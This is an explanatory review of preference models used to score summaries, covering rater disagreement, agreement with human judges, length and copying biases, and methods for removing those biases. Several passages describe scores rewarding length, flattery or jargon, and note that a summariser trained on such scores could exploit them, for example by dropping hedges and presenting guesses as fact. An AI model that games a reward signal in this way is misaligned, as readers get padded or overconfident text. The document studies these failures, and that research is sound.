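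In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of chatbot answers. Over 75% of disagreements involved matters such as an unclear request, or how long or technical an answer should be, rather than mistakes. Yet Bradley-Terry models scored the two answers about as far apart when raters disagreed as when they agreed, even when trained on every individual vote instead of the majority choice. Models that predict a range of scores for each answer were better at telling the two kinds of pair apart. Summaries leave less room for taste than open-ended chat, but raters still differ over length and detail.

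The score also comes without any indication of how reliable it is. A model trained on thousands of relationship posts and no legal contracts may give 0.8 to a summary of either. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the Bradley-Terry model is a special case of a broader approach in which the quality of each text is a probability distribution. Bradley-Terry assumes a single fixed value per text, so it cannot represent uncertainty about that value. Developers can roughly estimate this uncertainty by training several models and checking whether their scores differ.

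### Does the rule hold for summaries?

The Bradley-Terry model predicts that if raters choose A over B by 2 to 1 and B over C by 3 to 1, they will choose A over C by 6 to 1. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested this prediction on 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between the answers of two anonymous chatbots.

The researchers suspected that the rule would fail for texts that closely resemble each other. If two summaries are identical except that one gets a name wrong, nearly everyone will choose the correct one. But the same two might do about equally well against a summary in a completely different style, because raters would choose by taste. A single score per text cannot capture both results. To measure the effect, the researchers multiplied the score gap by a number k, which is 1 if the rule holds and greater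 than 1 if votes are more one-sided than it predicts. Between versions of the same chatbot, k was 1.37, which raises a predicted 70% of votes to 76%.

This result does not necessarily hold for preference models, because Chatbot Arena gives each chatbot one score for all requests, while a preference model scores each text separately. But two summaries of the same post by the same summariser are the closest thing to copies, and such pairs made up about two fifths of the 2020 training data. Bakshi and colleagues therefore ran a second test on 177,467 comparisons from OpenAI's full released set, which includes the comparisons used for evaluation.

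Here they estimated the quality of each summary separately, using all the comparisons involving it and adjusting for differences between raters and for the order of presentation. They set k to 1 for pairs of a human-written and a machine-written summary. For two summaries by the same summariser, they estimated k at 1.17 (95% interval 1.08 to 1.24). They had chosen the method and the main outcome before looking at the results.

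Further checks weakened the finding. k was only 1.02 in the training portion alone and 1.08 in the evaluation portion, and both intervals included 1. Pairs of summaries with more similar meanings produced less one-sided votes, the opposite of what the theory predicts. When the researchers made their calculation more precise, k for summarisers from different families rose to 1.15, nearly as high as for the same summariser. When they tested their method on artificial data with known values of k, it was off by up to about half the size of the effect they had found. They call the test inconclusive. The estimate for the training portion, which matters most for the preference model, suggests that any violation there is small.

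If the figure of 1.17 were right, two summaries by the same summariser with a gap of 0.8 would split raters 72 to 28 instead of 69 to 31. Their ranking would stay the same, so best-of-n selection would keep the same summary. Reinforcement learning is more sensitive, because its result depends on the size of the gap relative to the penalty for moving away from the starting point. A preference model fitted to both kinds of pairs with one set of scores would make the gaps between a summariser's own outputs somewhat too small, so training would favour the better outputs less strongly than the raters' choices justify.

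## How closely the scores follow human judgement

Stiennon and colleagues tested their preference models in the same way as ROUGE, by counting how often they gave the higher score to the summary a rater had chosen. The comparisons were held back from training, and each paired two summaries of a Reddit post from the smaller imitating summariser. The training data contained many such summaries, so the test material was about as similar to it as held-back material can be.

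| Judge | Agreement with a rater |
|---|---|
| Choosing the longer summary | 54.4% |
| ROUGE | 57.7% |
| Choosing the summary that a large imitating summariser finds more probable | 61.9% |
| Preference model, 1.3 billion parameters | 65.8% |
| Another rater | 68.6% |
| Preference model, 6.7 billion parameters | 70.8% |
| Majority of at least three other raters | 74.4% |

The larger preference model predicted a rater's choice about as well as another rater did. Its two-point lead is within the margin of error, and on summaries from the larger imitating summariser, the model scored 69.7% and another rater 70.8%. The model also agreed with the researchers' own choices about as often as raters did (78.0% and 77.7%). Agreement is lower, for both models and people, on news articles and on summaries from a summariser trained on human judgements.

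The 61.9% in the table required no training on human judgements. An imitating summariser assigns a probability to any text, and the summary to which it gave the higher probability was often the one the rater chose. A preference model starts from such a summariser, so training on the raters' comparisons added about nine points to the larger summariser's agreement with the raters.

### Why another rater is not the ceiling

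A model that predicts a rater's judgements as well as another rater does may still have room to improve. When two raters disagree, either may have made a mistake, but a judge that made no mistakes would disagree with a rater only when that rater was wrong.

A rough calculation shows how much room this leaves. Suppose that one summary in each pair is really better and that every rater picks it with the same probability q, independently of the others. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so:

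q² + (1 − q)² = 0.686

This gives a q of about 0.80. If the model is right with probability m, it agrees with a rater when:

mq + (1 − m)(1 − q) = 0.708

This gives an m of about 0.84, so on these assumptions the model is right about 84% of the time and each rater 80%. A perfect judge would agree with a single rater 80% of the time, so the model's 70.8% agreement is about nine points below that of a perfect judge.

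A preference model can be more reliable than the individual raters it learned from because their separate errors largely cancel out. "Reliable" here only means that the model picks the summary most raters would pick. If raters tend to overlook a single invented fact, a model that also overlooks it is counted as correct.

The panel's figure is a check on the calculation. Three raters who are each right 80% of the time would have a correct majority about 90% of the time, and a fourth rater would agree with that majority 74.4% of the time. This matches the figure in the table exactly, but with a standard error of two points, the exact match is luck.

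Other figures fit less well. The larger model should agree with a panel about 77% of the time, but it agreed only 72.5% of the time, with a standard error of almost four points. The two preference models should agree with each other 68% of the time if their errors were independent, but they agreed 78.8% of the time. They were trained on the same comparisons, so they probably share many of their mistakes. Agreement between two such models is weaker evidence than agreement between two people.

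The calculation also assumes that all comparisons are equally hard, which is false, since raters split evenly on some pairs and were unanimous on others. In the extreme case, everyone would make the same choice on 37% of pairs, and the other 63% would be coin tosses. Two raters would then agree on all of the clear pairs and half of the rest, which again comes to about 68.6%. Nobody can predict a coin toss, so no judge could agree with a rater more often than that. The model would already have reached the ceiling, and the 84% accuracy figure would be meaningless for most pairs because they would have no right answer.

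The true ceiling must lie between these cases, from 69% to 80%. The panel's result suggests that it is in the upper part of that range. A panel predicted a rater's choice nearly six points better than one person did, whereas it would have done no better if raters had chosen at random on the hard pairs. However, panels existed only for pairs that several raters had judged, and those pairs may not be typical.

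Human judges sometimes agree so little with one another that matching their level of agreement is a very low standard for a model. In *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* (2026), human experts and language models ranked three summaries of each of 100 documents by relevance. Agreement, measured by a weighted kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was only 0.11 among the experts, compared with 0.36 among the language models and 0.16 between the two groups. The models agreed with the experts slightly more than the experts agreed with one another, but with values this low, it is hard to tell from the result whether anyone's ranking was good.

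### More comparisons and larger models

Stiennon and colleagues also measured how a preference model improves with scale. They trained seven models of 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy on held-back pairs by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the number of parameters raised it by about 1.8.

Going from 1.3 to 6.7 billion parameters is a little over two doublings, which predicts a gain of about four points, close to the five in the table. To gain another five points from data alone, a developer would need to double the data four and a half more times, to about 1.5 million comparisons. That is more than twenty times as many as OpenAI's contractors made. This estimate is optimistic because the gains have to shrink as agreement approaches its ceiling.

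### Coherence and informativeness

An agreement rate weights all comparisons equally, so it does not show whether the score reflects some qualities better than others. This difference can determine how newer summaries are ranked. Raters in the study by Liu and colleagues found human-written summaries more informative and faithful than those of leading models, but less coherent. A preference model that scored mainly on coherence would therefore put some of these summaries in the wrong order.

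Gooding and Mansoor looked at the qualities separately, using SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries of CNN/DM articles that experts had graded for coherence, fluency, relevance and consistency. Coherence is how well the whole summary is organised, and fluency is how good its individual sentences are. Relevance, the selection of important content, is close to coverage. Consistency is factual agreement with the article.

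Four preference models of 13 billion parameters were each trained on only 2,000 of OpenAI's Reddit comparisons. All the comparisons had votes from more than one rater, and the four training sets differed in how much those raters agreed. One set contained the comparisons with the most agreement, one those with the least, one a balanced mixture, and one a random sample. The table shows how well each model's scores matched the experts' grades.

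| Training comparisons | Coherence | Relevance | Fluency | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed agreement | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| High agreement | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Low agreement | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| ROUGE-1, for comparison | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

These are Kendall correlations. Each is the share of item pairs that the model and the experts put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.54 means they agree on the order of 77% of pairs, and 0.74 means they agree on 87%.

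Three of the four models beat ROUGE-1 on both coherence and relevance, even though they had learned from a small number of Reddit comparisons and the test used news. The mixed-agreement model did best on both qualities but did worse than ROUGE-1 on consistency. It was also the most accurate of the four at predicting raters' choices on held-back Reddit comparisons, so a developer who looked only at this agreement rate would have picked a model whose scores followed factual accuracy rather poorly.

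The low-agreement model did badly on everything. Comparisons that split raters evenly provide little consistent information about which summary is better, so the model had little to learn from.

The differences between the other three models are harder to interpret. Gooding and Mansoor acknowledge that their random sample had nearly the same spread of agreement as their mixed set, yet the model trained on the random sample reached 0.69 on consistency and the one trained on the mixed set reached 0.35. The gap was about as wide at an earlier point in training. Either a small difference in the data has a large effect or much of the gap is due to chance. With only one model per set, there is no way to tell which, so the experiment is weak evidence that models learn accuracy from high-agreement data and coherence from mixed-agreement data.

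The meaning of these correlations also depends on whether the researchers compared single summaries or each summariser's average score over all the documents. Averages nearly always give higher correlations. Suppose one summariser's output is better than another's by 0.3 on every document, and each score contains a random error with a standard deviation of 1. On any one document, the better summary gets the higher score only 58% of the time. Averaged over 100 documents, the better summariser comes out ahead 98% of the time. Averaging does not remove errors that favour the same summariser on every document, such as a bias towards length.

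Gooding and Mansoor do not state whether they compared whole summarisers or individual summaries. Whole summarisers seem more likely, because ROUGE-2 had a correlation of 0.59 with consistency in their results, about twice what Böhm and colleagues found when they compared ROUGE with people's grades of news summaries. If so, the results support using a preference model to rank summarisers, but they do not show that its score can pick the more coherent or informative of two summaries of the same article, which best-of-n selection requires.

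Stiennon and colleagues tested the preference models' sensitivity to coherence by scoring three sentences from a post in their original order and again after shuffling. The larger model gave the original order the higher score about 76% of the time, whether the sentences came from the beginning of the post or from random places in it. The smaller model did so 68% of the time for sentences from the beginning and 61% for sentences from random places. Both models did better than ROUGE, which is largely insensitive to sentence order, but they often scored the shuffled version at least as high, even though most readers would notice the shuffling at once. One likely reason is that nearly all the summaries in the project were coherent, so coherence seldom affected raters' choices.

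In a minimal test of relevance, two preference models chose between a post's own title and the title of another post from the same forum. Both chose the right title at least 97% of the time, so the score clearly depends on the post, not only on how well the summary reads. However, a title about someone else's problem is much easier to reject than a summary that leaves out one important point.

### Accuracy

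To test whether their preference models give accurate summaries higher scores, Stiennon and colleagues altered summaries so that the people in them swapped roles. For example, "I forgot to give my boss my schedule" might become "My boss forgot to give me her schedule". The larger model scored the original summary higher 97.4% of the time, and the smaller one 93.1%.

This is a strong result on a fairly easy kind of error. Swapping roles often produces a story that sounds odd even to someone who has not read the post. A model could therefore reject many of these summaries as implausible without using the post, but it could not detect a wrong date or amount of money this way.

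In a subtler test, raters made small edits to improve existing summaries, and different raters then compared the two versions without knowing which had been edited. The larger model gave the edited version the higher score 83.7% of the time, and people preferred it 85.6% of the time. The model did worse when the edit made the summary shorter. Although the overall rates were similar, the model and the raters chose the same version in only 77% of cases.

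An edit that changes a summary's meaning may change its score only modestly, which these percentages do not show. One rater corrected "She doesn't like me and I don't like her" to "She doesn't like me and I still like her". This reversed the meaning of half the summary but raised the score by only 0.64. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, that gap means the model predicts that only 65% of raters would prefer the corrected version. In another case, a rater changed "I lost a good friend" to "I lost a good phone", in a story about a friend who had smashed the writer's phone, and the score fell by 0.64.

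Stiennon and colleagues drew these examples at random from small edits that had changed the score by more than 0.5, which means many other small corrections will have changed it by less. The model usually scores an accurate summary above an inaccurate one if they are otherwise equal. But accuracy is rarely the only difference between two summaries, and one with a fact reversed could make up 0.64 by covering a little more of the post. The raters' choices also penalised small factual errors only slightly.

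Another approach is to train a separate model to judge only accuracy. Gehrmann tested this on SEAHORSE, a collection of over 100,000 human judgements of summaries in several languages. Among other things, the raters judged whether everything in a summary was attributable to the article, meaning that the article supports it. The SEAHORSE team had trained a metric on these judgements. Gehrmann gave several general language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same instructions as the human raters and compared their answers with the raters' on 7,793 summaries.

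The trained metric's correlation with the human answers was 0.59, while the general models' correlations ranged from 0.42 to 0.50. The experiment supports the idea that direct training on accuracy can produce a better judge of accuracy than a much more capable general model, but it did not test preference models. The general models were prompted with a written question, answered yes or no, and had no training on the raters' answers. The metric gives a score, like a preference model, but it learned from verdicts on one quality rather than from overall choices between summaries.

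The trained metric learned from the same collection it was tested on, so its lead over the prompted judges may come partly from having picked up the habits of those particular raters. Gehrmann mentions this possibility and notes that another group found prompted judges ahead of trained metrics in a similar test. Two of the strongest prompted judges gave the same answer 89% of the time, whereas human raters agreed with each other only 73% of the time. The prompted judges matched the human answers 70% to 74% of the time, about as often as another person would. Some of their apparent errors may therefore be mistakes by the raters. The models in the test date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap may be different for current ones.

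### Usefulness

Raters judge how good a summary seems, but whether it helps a reader depends on what the reader is trying to do. A summary that is ideal for one task may be useless for another. For example, a friend helping a woman with two jobs write an apology needs to know that her boss frightens people, while a colleague looking for someone to cover a shift only needs to know that the woman has no shifts this week.

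*Is Summary Useful or Not?* (Pu, Gao and Wan, 2023) measured how useful summaries were for three tasks. Graduate students read either a news article or one of nine summaries of it, eight written by machines and one by a person. They then answered questions about the article, chose topic labels for it, or judged how similar two articles were. The platform recorded their answers and how long the students took.

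| Task and measure | Full article | Human-written summary | Average of all summaries | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about the article, exact answers | 51% | 27% | 24% | 61% |
| Topic labels, accuracy | 88% | 91% | 89% | 59% |
| Similarity, correlation with the correct rating | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 42% |

Summaries saved a great deal of time on all three tasks. On average, they did not reduce accuracy for topic labels or similarity, and the human-written summaries improved it. For questions about details, people who had read a summary gave half as many exact answers as people who had read the article.

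The best summariser also changed with the task. Summaries by GPT-3, an early general language model from OpenAI, ranked second for topic labels and second to last for questions. They tended to give the gist of a story and leave out names, ages and dates, while summarisers fine-tuned on news highlights kept such details. Across summarisers, results on questions and labels were almost uncorrelated. The ranking for labels is uncertain, because less than three points separated the best machine summariser from the worst. The gaps were much larger for questions, where the general summaries were clearly less useful.

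Pu and colleagues then checked 14 automatic measures, including ROUGE but no preference models, against these results. All 14 correlated strongly, at 0.75 or higher, with each summariser's overall performance on the questions. Most correlated only weakly or moderately with overall performance on the other two tasks, and correlations for single summaries were much lower on all three.

People's own ratings are also an imperfect guide to summary quality. *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* (Guo, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) compared human-written plain-language summaries of medical research with six versions by GPT-4. 150 readers without medical training answered multiple-choice questions about each summary and graded it. They gave the human and GPT-4 versions similar grades for simplicity, coherence, informativeness and faithfulness, but answered significantly more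 questions correctly after reading the human versions. A separate task, in which they wrote down what they remembered, showed no significant difference.

Ratings still have some value. In a stricter subset of the data, which excluded careless and unusually fast or slow readers, people who graded a summary higher also answered more questions correctly. When a grade was one standard deviation higher, accuracy was about 0.04 to 0.05 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. The link held for every quality they graded, but it was too weak for a small difference in ratings to show which summary people would understand better.

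The same study comes closest to testing a preference model on summaries. It includes LENS, a metric trained on human preferences between simplified texts. LENS scores had no detectable relation to how well readers answered the questions. Of the ten automatic measures, only QAEval had a significant relation. QAEval generates questions from a reference summary and checks whether another model can answer them from the summary under test. Because LENS was built to judge simplification, its result does not establish how well a model trained on comparisons of summaries would do.

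Readers sometimes give higher ratings to the summaries they understand better. In *ReLay*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) had 50 readers without medical training read three expert-written summaries of health research and three that GPT-5.2 wrote for them personally. Before each personal summary, the reader asked a chatbot at least three questions about the research, and the model used the conversation to decide what to explain. Readers understood the personal summaries better and rated them higher. Part of the improvement in understanding may come from the conversation itself, because readers could learn about the research before seeing the summary. The expert-written summaries also always came first, so practice may have helped. Chan and colleagues found that personalising summaries could also add invented information and reinforce readers' existing biases, which a reader who likes the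 result may not notice.

The results also depend on which human-written texts are used for comparison. In *From complexity to clarity* (2024), readers understood scientific findings better from simple texts by a GPT model than from more complex texts in the journal *PNAS*. This is compatible with the result of Guo and colleagues, because their human-written texts were already meant for non-specialists. A machine-written summary can be easier to understand than a scientist's prose but harder than a good plain-language version by a person.

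No published study appears to have tested whether a summary preference model's scores predict how well readers perform a task. The closest evidence comes from research on step-by-step plans. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025), 126 people used plans written by language models to answer 300 multi-step questions. The researchers recorded 4,388 attempts to follow a plan and 5,584 choices between plans, and also had preference models judge the plans. Neither the people's choices nor the models' accurately predicted which plans led to correct answers. People succeeded about as often with plans they had preferred as with plans they had rejected, so differences in individual taste do not explain the mismatch. They tended to choose plans that were short and resembled the question, but neither feature predicted success.

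Summaries may be easier to judge than plans, since readers can often tell whether a summary has answered their question, while the flaw in a plan may appear only when someone tries to follow it. But a preference model for summaries has no information about who is reading or why, so it has to give a summary the same score for every reader. *Information Satisfaction* (2026) proposes a measure that takes the reader into account. A language model splits a summary into single facts and then judges whether each fact is relevant to a reader with a stated role, field and set of needs. The same summary can then get a high score for one reader and a low one for another.

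## Length, copying and other features that raise the score

A comparison does not show which feature of the winning summary mattered, so a preference model can learn to score longer summaries higher even when the extra words are worthless.

### How a slight tendency grows

When the larger imitating summariser wrote both summaries of a Reddit post, raters chose the longer one 56.9% of the time. A preference model that could detect only which summary was longer would correctly give the longer one a 57% chance of being preferred. But a developer who kept the higher-scoring summary would keep the longer one every time, although raters would have preferred the shorter one in 43% of cases. A real model also detects other differences, so length decides the choice only when those differences nearly cancel out.

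Training can also make a preference model overvalue length, probably because length is easier for a network to measure than factual accuracy, which requires comparing the summary with the post. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found an early example in question answering. In their main dataset of human comparisons, people chose the longer answer only 55.7% of the time. But when a preference model trained on those comparisons scored eight answers to each question, the average correlation between score and length was 0.72.

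To find out why, the researchers tracked the gap between the model's scores for the two answers in each training comparison over several passes through the data. Most gaps stayed near zero, so the model had learned little from most comparisons. The preferred answer was usually the longer one when the model was confident and right, and the shorter one when it was confident and wrong. A small number of easy comparisons had apparently taught it to rely on length. The model was weak, matching only 61.5% of held-back choices, and the answers averaged 169 tokens, several times the length of the Reddit summaries.

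Singhal and colleagues also trained a chatbot without a preference model, rewarding it only for getting close to a target length. Prompted language models, acting as simulated judges, preferred its answers to the original chatbot's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for a chatbot trained on the preference model's scores. The longest of eight answers from the original chatbot won only 48% of the time, so training for length must have improved something besides length.

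Training can make preference models overvalue features other than length. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite chatbot answers to increase one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each pair of versions, and four preference models scored them. In a sample of those models' training data, people had chosen the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one of the two answers contained it. On the pairs rewritten to increase jargon, the models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. Averaged across all five features, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with the human choices and +0.36 with the models' choices.

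The rewriting may explain part of this contrast. Jargon in an ordinary answer can be a sign of expertise, but adding it to a clear answer usually makes the answer worse. A strong preference is also not always a bias. The models greatly favoured lists, but people did too, and the models and people disagreed on only about 15% of those pairs.

### Is the longer summary actually better?

Longer summaries often contain more information. Stiennon and colleagues estimated how raters' overall grades for news summaries, on a scale from 1 to 7, changed with length. Summaries from the larger summariser trained on human judgements averaged 175 characters, and an extra 100 characters was associated with a grade 0.87 points higher. The published highlights averaged 314 characters, and the same addition was associated with an increase of only 0.14 points. Very short summaries seem to gain the most from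 extra length.

The same pattern appears in SummEval, a collection of expert-graded news summaries. *Exploring the features used for summary evaluation by Human and GPT* (Sadeghi, Milios and Rudzicz, 2025) found that word count was among the features that correlated most with human grades for relevance, though the trend for coherence was less clear. A preference model whose scores didn't correlate with length might therefore misjudge relevance. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which proposes a way to remove length bias, also questions whether zero correlation is the right goal.

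A better standard is how much raters themselves favour length. On the Reddit pairs mentioned above, the larger preference model chose the longer summary 60.3% of the time, compared with 56.9% for raters. Raters' mistakes may explain this gap, because they pull the raters' figure towards 50%. Two raters agreed on 70.8% of these pairs. Under the simple assumptions used earlier to estimate the ceiling, this means each rater was right about 82% of the time, and a rater who made no mistakes would have chosen the longer summary about 61% of the time.

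The same calculation for copying gives about 60%, and the model chose the summary with more copied text 58.0% of the time. On ordinary pairs, the model therefore relied on length and copying about as much as the raters' choices justified, provided that the raters' errors were unrelated to both. It also learned any preference the raters had for copied text.

General language models can link length and quality much more strongly. In *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences*, Oh and colleagues asked several models to write summaries that deserved each grade from 1 to 5. When asked for a higher grade, GPT-4o nearly always wrote a longer summary. It also tended to use more words that were not in the post, which the human raters mildly disliked. The models weighted features more like the human raters did when choosing between existing summaries.

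### When the better summary is shorter

In ordinary pairs of summaries, the longer one is often better, so a bias toward length can go unnoticed. The hand-edited summaries from Stiennon and colleagues include cases where the longer summary is not better. The table shows how often each judge preferred the edited version.

| Effect of the edit | Smaller model | Larger model | Other raters |
|---|---|---|---|
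| Made the summary longer | 86.8% | 89.2% | 88.6% |
| Made the summary shorter | 63.6% | 66.0% | 76.2% |

The larger model matched the raters when an improvement added text, but fell ten points behind them when it removed text. The model's overall result was still close to the raters' because, judging by the averages, about three quarters of the edits made summaries longer. Raters also favored improved versions less often when they were shorter, perhaps because an editor sometimes cut something that another reader wanted, but that can explain only about half of the model's drop. When someone improves a summary by cutting it, the larger model still scores the original at least as high about a third of the time.

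In some artificial tests, the longer text contained no more information than the shorter one. In one, the models compared a post's title with the same title repeated twice. Oddly, the smaller model scored the single title higher 84.6% of the time, while the larger, better model did so only 58.4% of the time. Raters would rarely have seen such a summary, so the training data probably did little to teach either model to penalise repetition.

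In another test, Stiennon and colleagues added "What should I do?" to reference summaries from r/tifu, a forum where people tell embarrassing stories rather than ask for advice. The smaller model scored the original summary higher only 34.3% of the time, while the larger model did so 74.5% of the time. Most of the training posts came from relationship forums, where a summary that left out the request for advice would often lose to one that included it. The smaller model had apparently learned to reward the request even when the post didn't make one.

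The models also scored reference summaries against sentences copied from the post. The larger model scored the reference summary above the first two sentences 73.8% of the time, but above the first three only 56.4% of the time. The third sentence may have added something useful. It is harder to argue that for three sentences picked at random from the post, yet the model scored the reference summary above them only 59.5% of the time. The posters wrote the reference summaries and some were poor, so even a perfect judge would not score 100%.

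### Adjusting human results for length

Length also complicates human judgments of summarisers. The summarisers that Stiennon and colleagues trained on a preference model's scores wrote longer summaries than the posters did, so raters may have preferred those summaries partly for their length. The researchers estimated the effect of length in three steps.

First, for each human comparison, they recorded which summariser had written each summary and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. The logarithm treats twice as long and half as long as equal and opposite differences. Next, they fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a choice from these two facts. It can be written as:

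P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(a_A − a_B + b × log(length of A / length of B))

Here a_A and a_B are the strengths of the two summarisers, and b is the value of extra length. Setting the log ratio to zero then gives the predicted result if both summaries had been equally long.

Suppose, with invented values, that A's strength is 0.62 greater than B's, the length coefficient b is 1.25, and A's summaries are 20% longer. The length term is 1.25 × log(1.2), or 0.23, so the total is 0.85 and raters should prefer A 70% of the time. Without the length term, the total is 0.62 and they should prefer A 65% of the time.

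Adjusting for length lowered raters' preference for the larger trained summariser over the reference summaries by about five points, to roughly 65%. Length also explained about a third of the trained summariser's lead over an imitating summariser of the same size. When the researchers grouped summaries by length, the trained summariser was ahead at every length.

For news, an article's first three sentences scored 0.69 points higher than the published highlights. A similar adjustment, applied to grades instead of choices, cut this gap to 0.14 points.

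The adjustment cannot separate length from what the extra words contain. One summary for the woman with two jobs might be longer because it mentions that her boss frightens people, and another might be equally long because it makes the same point twice. The regression removes the same amount of credit from both. If summaries are longer because they are more complete, the 65% understates how good they are. The formula also uses a single value of b for every summariser, although extra length seems, from the news grades, to raise some summarisers' grades much more than others'. The adjustment corrects only the human comparison between summarisers, so the preference model's scores remain as biased as before.

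### Removing the bias from the scores

Developers can try to correct the training data, the model or the scores it produces. Nearly all the evidence on these methods comes from chat, question answering and mathematics, so their effect on summaries is uncertain.

Singhal and colleagues tried balancing the data by discarding comparisons until, for each size of length difference, the longer answer won as often as it lost. On their human comparisons, this cut the correlation between score and length from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On technical questions ranked by user votes, the correlation nearly vanished, but accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%. On dialogues with machine-made preferences, the correlation hardly changed. Adding comparisons between a real answer and an answer to a different question worked better. On the human data, it cut the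 correlation from 0.72 to 0.35 and raised accuracy slightly, to 62.5%.

Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs to the training data in which the version with exaggerated length, jargon or another feature was labeled as worse. Their models then disagreed with the human majority on 32.5% of pairs, down from 39.4%, and their scores on a general benchmark changed little.

Other methods change what the model learns. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) describes an earlier remedy, ODIN, which splits the score into a quality part and a length part and discards the length part before training a chatbot. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) adds a training term that discourages the model from relying on irrelevant features. With a stronger term, the model ranked shorter answers higher, but that alone does not show that its rankings were more accurate.

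Correcting finished scores takes fewer resources. The simplest method subtracts a fixed amount for each character. A more flexible one fits a smooth curve to estimate how scores depend on length, then subtracts that estimate. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) compared both with a method that changes neuron activity inside the model. They found the neurons whose activity varied with length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text or the share of words repeated from the question, the feature closest to copying. They then fixed those neurons at their median values. The table shows the accuracy of one of their two preference models on chat answers.

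| Correction | Better answer has the richer style | Better answer has the plainer style | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Penalty per character | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Fitted curve | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| Fixed neurons | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

The fitted curve reversed the bias and left overall accuracy unchanged. Shinoda and colleagues emphasise that their method avoids this trade-off, but on this model it did so by changing very little. The crude penalty gave the best overall accuracy on both models they tested.

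Training can also reverse a length bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) had five preference models compare wrong and correct answers to school mathematics problems. The correct answer was either concise or padded to more than twice that length. An older model did much better when the correct answer was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had selected training data to prevent a preference for long answers, did worse with the padded answers because they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

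To correct for length, Fein and colleagues averaged the model's internal representations of the padded answers, did the same for the concise ones, and used the difference between the two averages as the "length direction". They then removed the part along this direction from every answer's representation. In the older model, the correlation between score and length on a general benchmark fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy across the five models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

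A correction can also appear to work because researchers measure it the wrong way. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) retested the fitted curve on five preference models. Across all prompts together, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four newer models now gave higher scores to shorter answers on general requests and to longer ones on mathematics problems. These biases were often stronger than any length bias the models had before. Best-of-n selection only compares answers to the same prompt, so the correlation across all prompts is a poor guide to which answer it will keep. The same applies to summaries, since scores for different documents are not on a common scale.

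A correction that shortens the output can still make it worse in other ways. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small chatbot on a preference model's scores, with and without a length penalty. With the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the chatbot's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the penalty did not cause these problems.

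Preference models seem to score expressions of doubt poorly. In tests by Fein and colleagues, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer included such an expression. A summariser trained to score well with these models could leave out words such as "probably", which also saves space, and so present a poster's guess as fact.

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on removing biases and found that none had measured enough to rule out such a shift from one bias to another. They also proved that accuracy on a fixed set of test answers cannot rule it out, because the shift may appear only in texts selected using the corrected score or written by a model trained on it. They recommend checking those texts for length, confidence and flattery as well as correctness. A developer of summarisers would also need to check for copying, repetition and requests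 for advice that are not in the document.

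## Scores on unfamiliar documents and writers

A developer who trained a preference model on Reddit posts may want to use it on court rulings, or on the output of a summariser released a year later. Researchers call either change a distribution shift, a difference between the texts a preference model learned from and those it scores. New documents may contain kinds of information that no training comparison covered, and a new summariser may make mistakes that raters never saw. Both problems can affect scores even when nobody is selecting summaries or training a summariser to raise them.

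### From Reddit to news

Stiennon and colleagues trained their preference models only on comparisons of Reddit summaries, then had them score pairs of news summaries.

| Judge | Agreement with a rater on news |
|---|---|
| Another rater | 66.9% |
| Preference model, 6.7 billion parameters | 66.5% |
| Preference model, 1.3 billion parameters | 64.8% |
| Choosing the longer summary | 62.4% |
| Choosing the summary that a large imitating summariser finds more probable | 47.6% |

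The larger model agreed with a rater about as often as another rater did. (The paper's main text gives 62.4% for the smaller model, apparently a mix-up with the figure for length.) The writer was also unfamiliar, a summariser trained on news highlights.

However, choosing the longer summary did nearly as well. The length of this summariser's output had a standard deviation of about 100 characters, compared with about 30 for Reddit-trained summarisers on the same kind of articles, so length could affect raters' choices more than usual.

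The published percentages allow an estimate of how much the model relied on length. The model chose the longer summary in 64.7% of pairs, raters did so in 62.4%, and the model and raters agreed in 66.5%. If all three figures describe the same pairs, both chose the longer summary in 46.8% of them and both chose the shorter one in 19.7%. A rater therefore agreed with the model 72% of the time when the model chose the longer summary, but only 56% of the time when it chose the shorter one. The same calculation for Reddit summaries by the larger imitating summariser gives 72% and 66%.

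When the model preferred the shorter of two news summaries, raters agreed only slightly more than half the time. Its choice was still somewhat informative, because raters chose the shorter summary only 38% of the time overall. If the model and the raters had shared only a preference for length, they would have agreed on about 54% of pairs. Panels of at least three raters agreed with the model 80% of the time and chose the longer summary only 57.5% of the time, but they judged only about 40 pairs.

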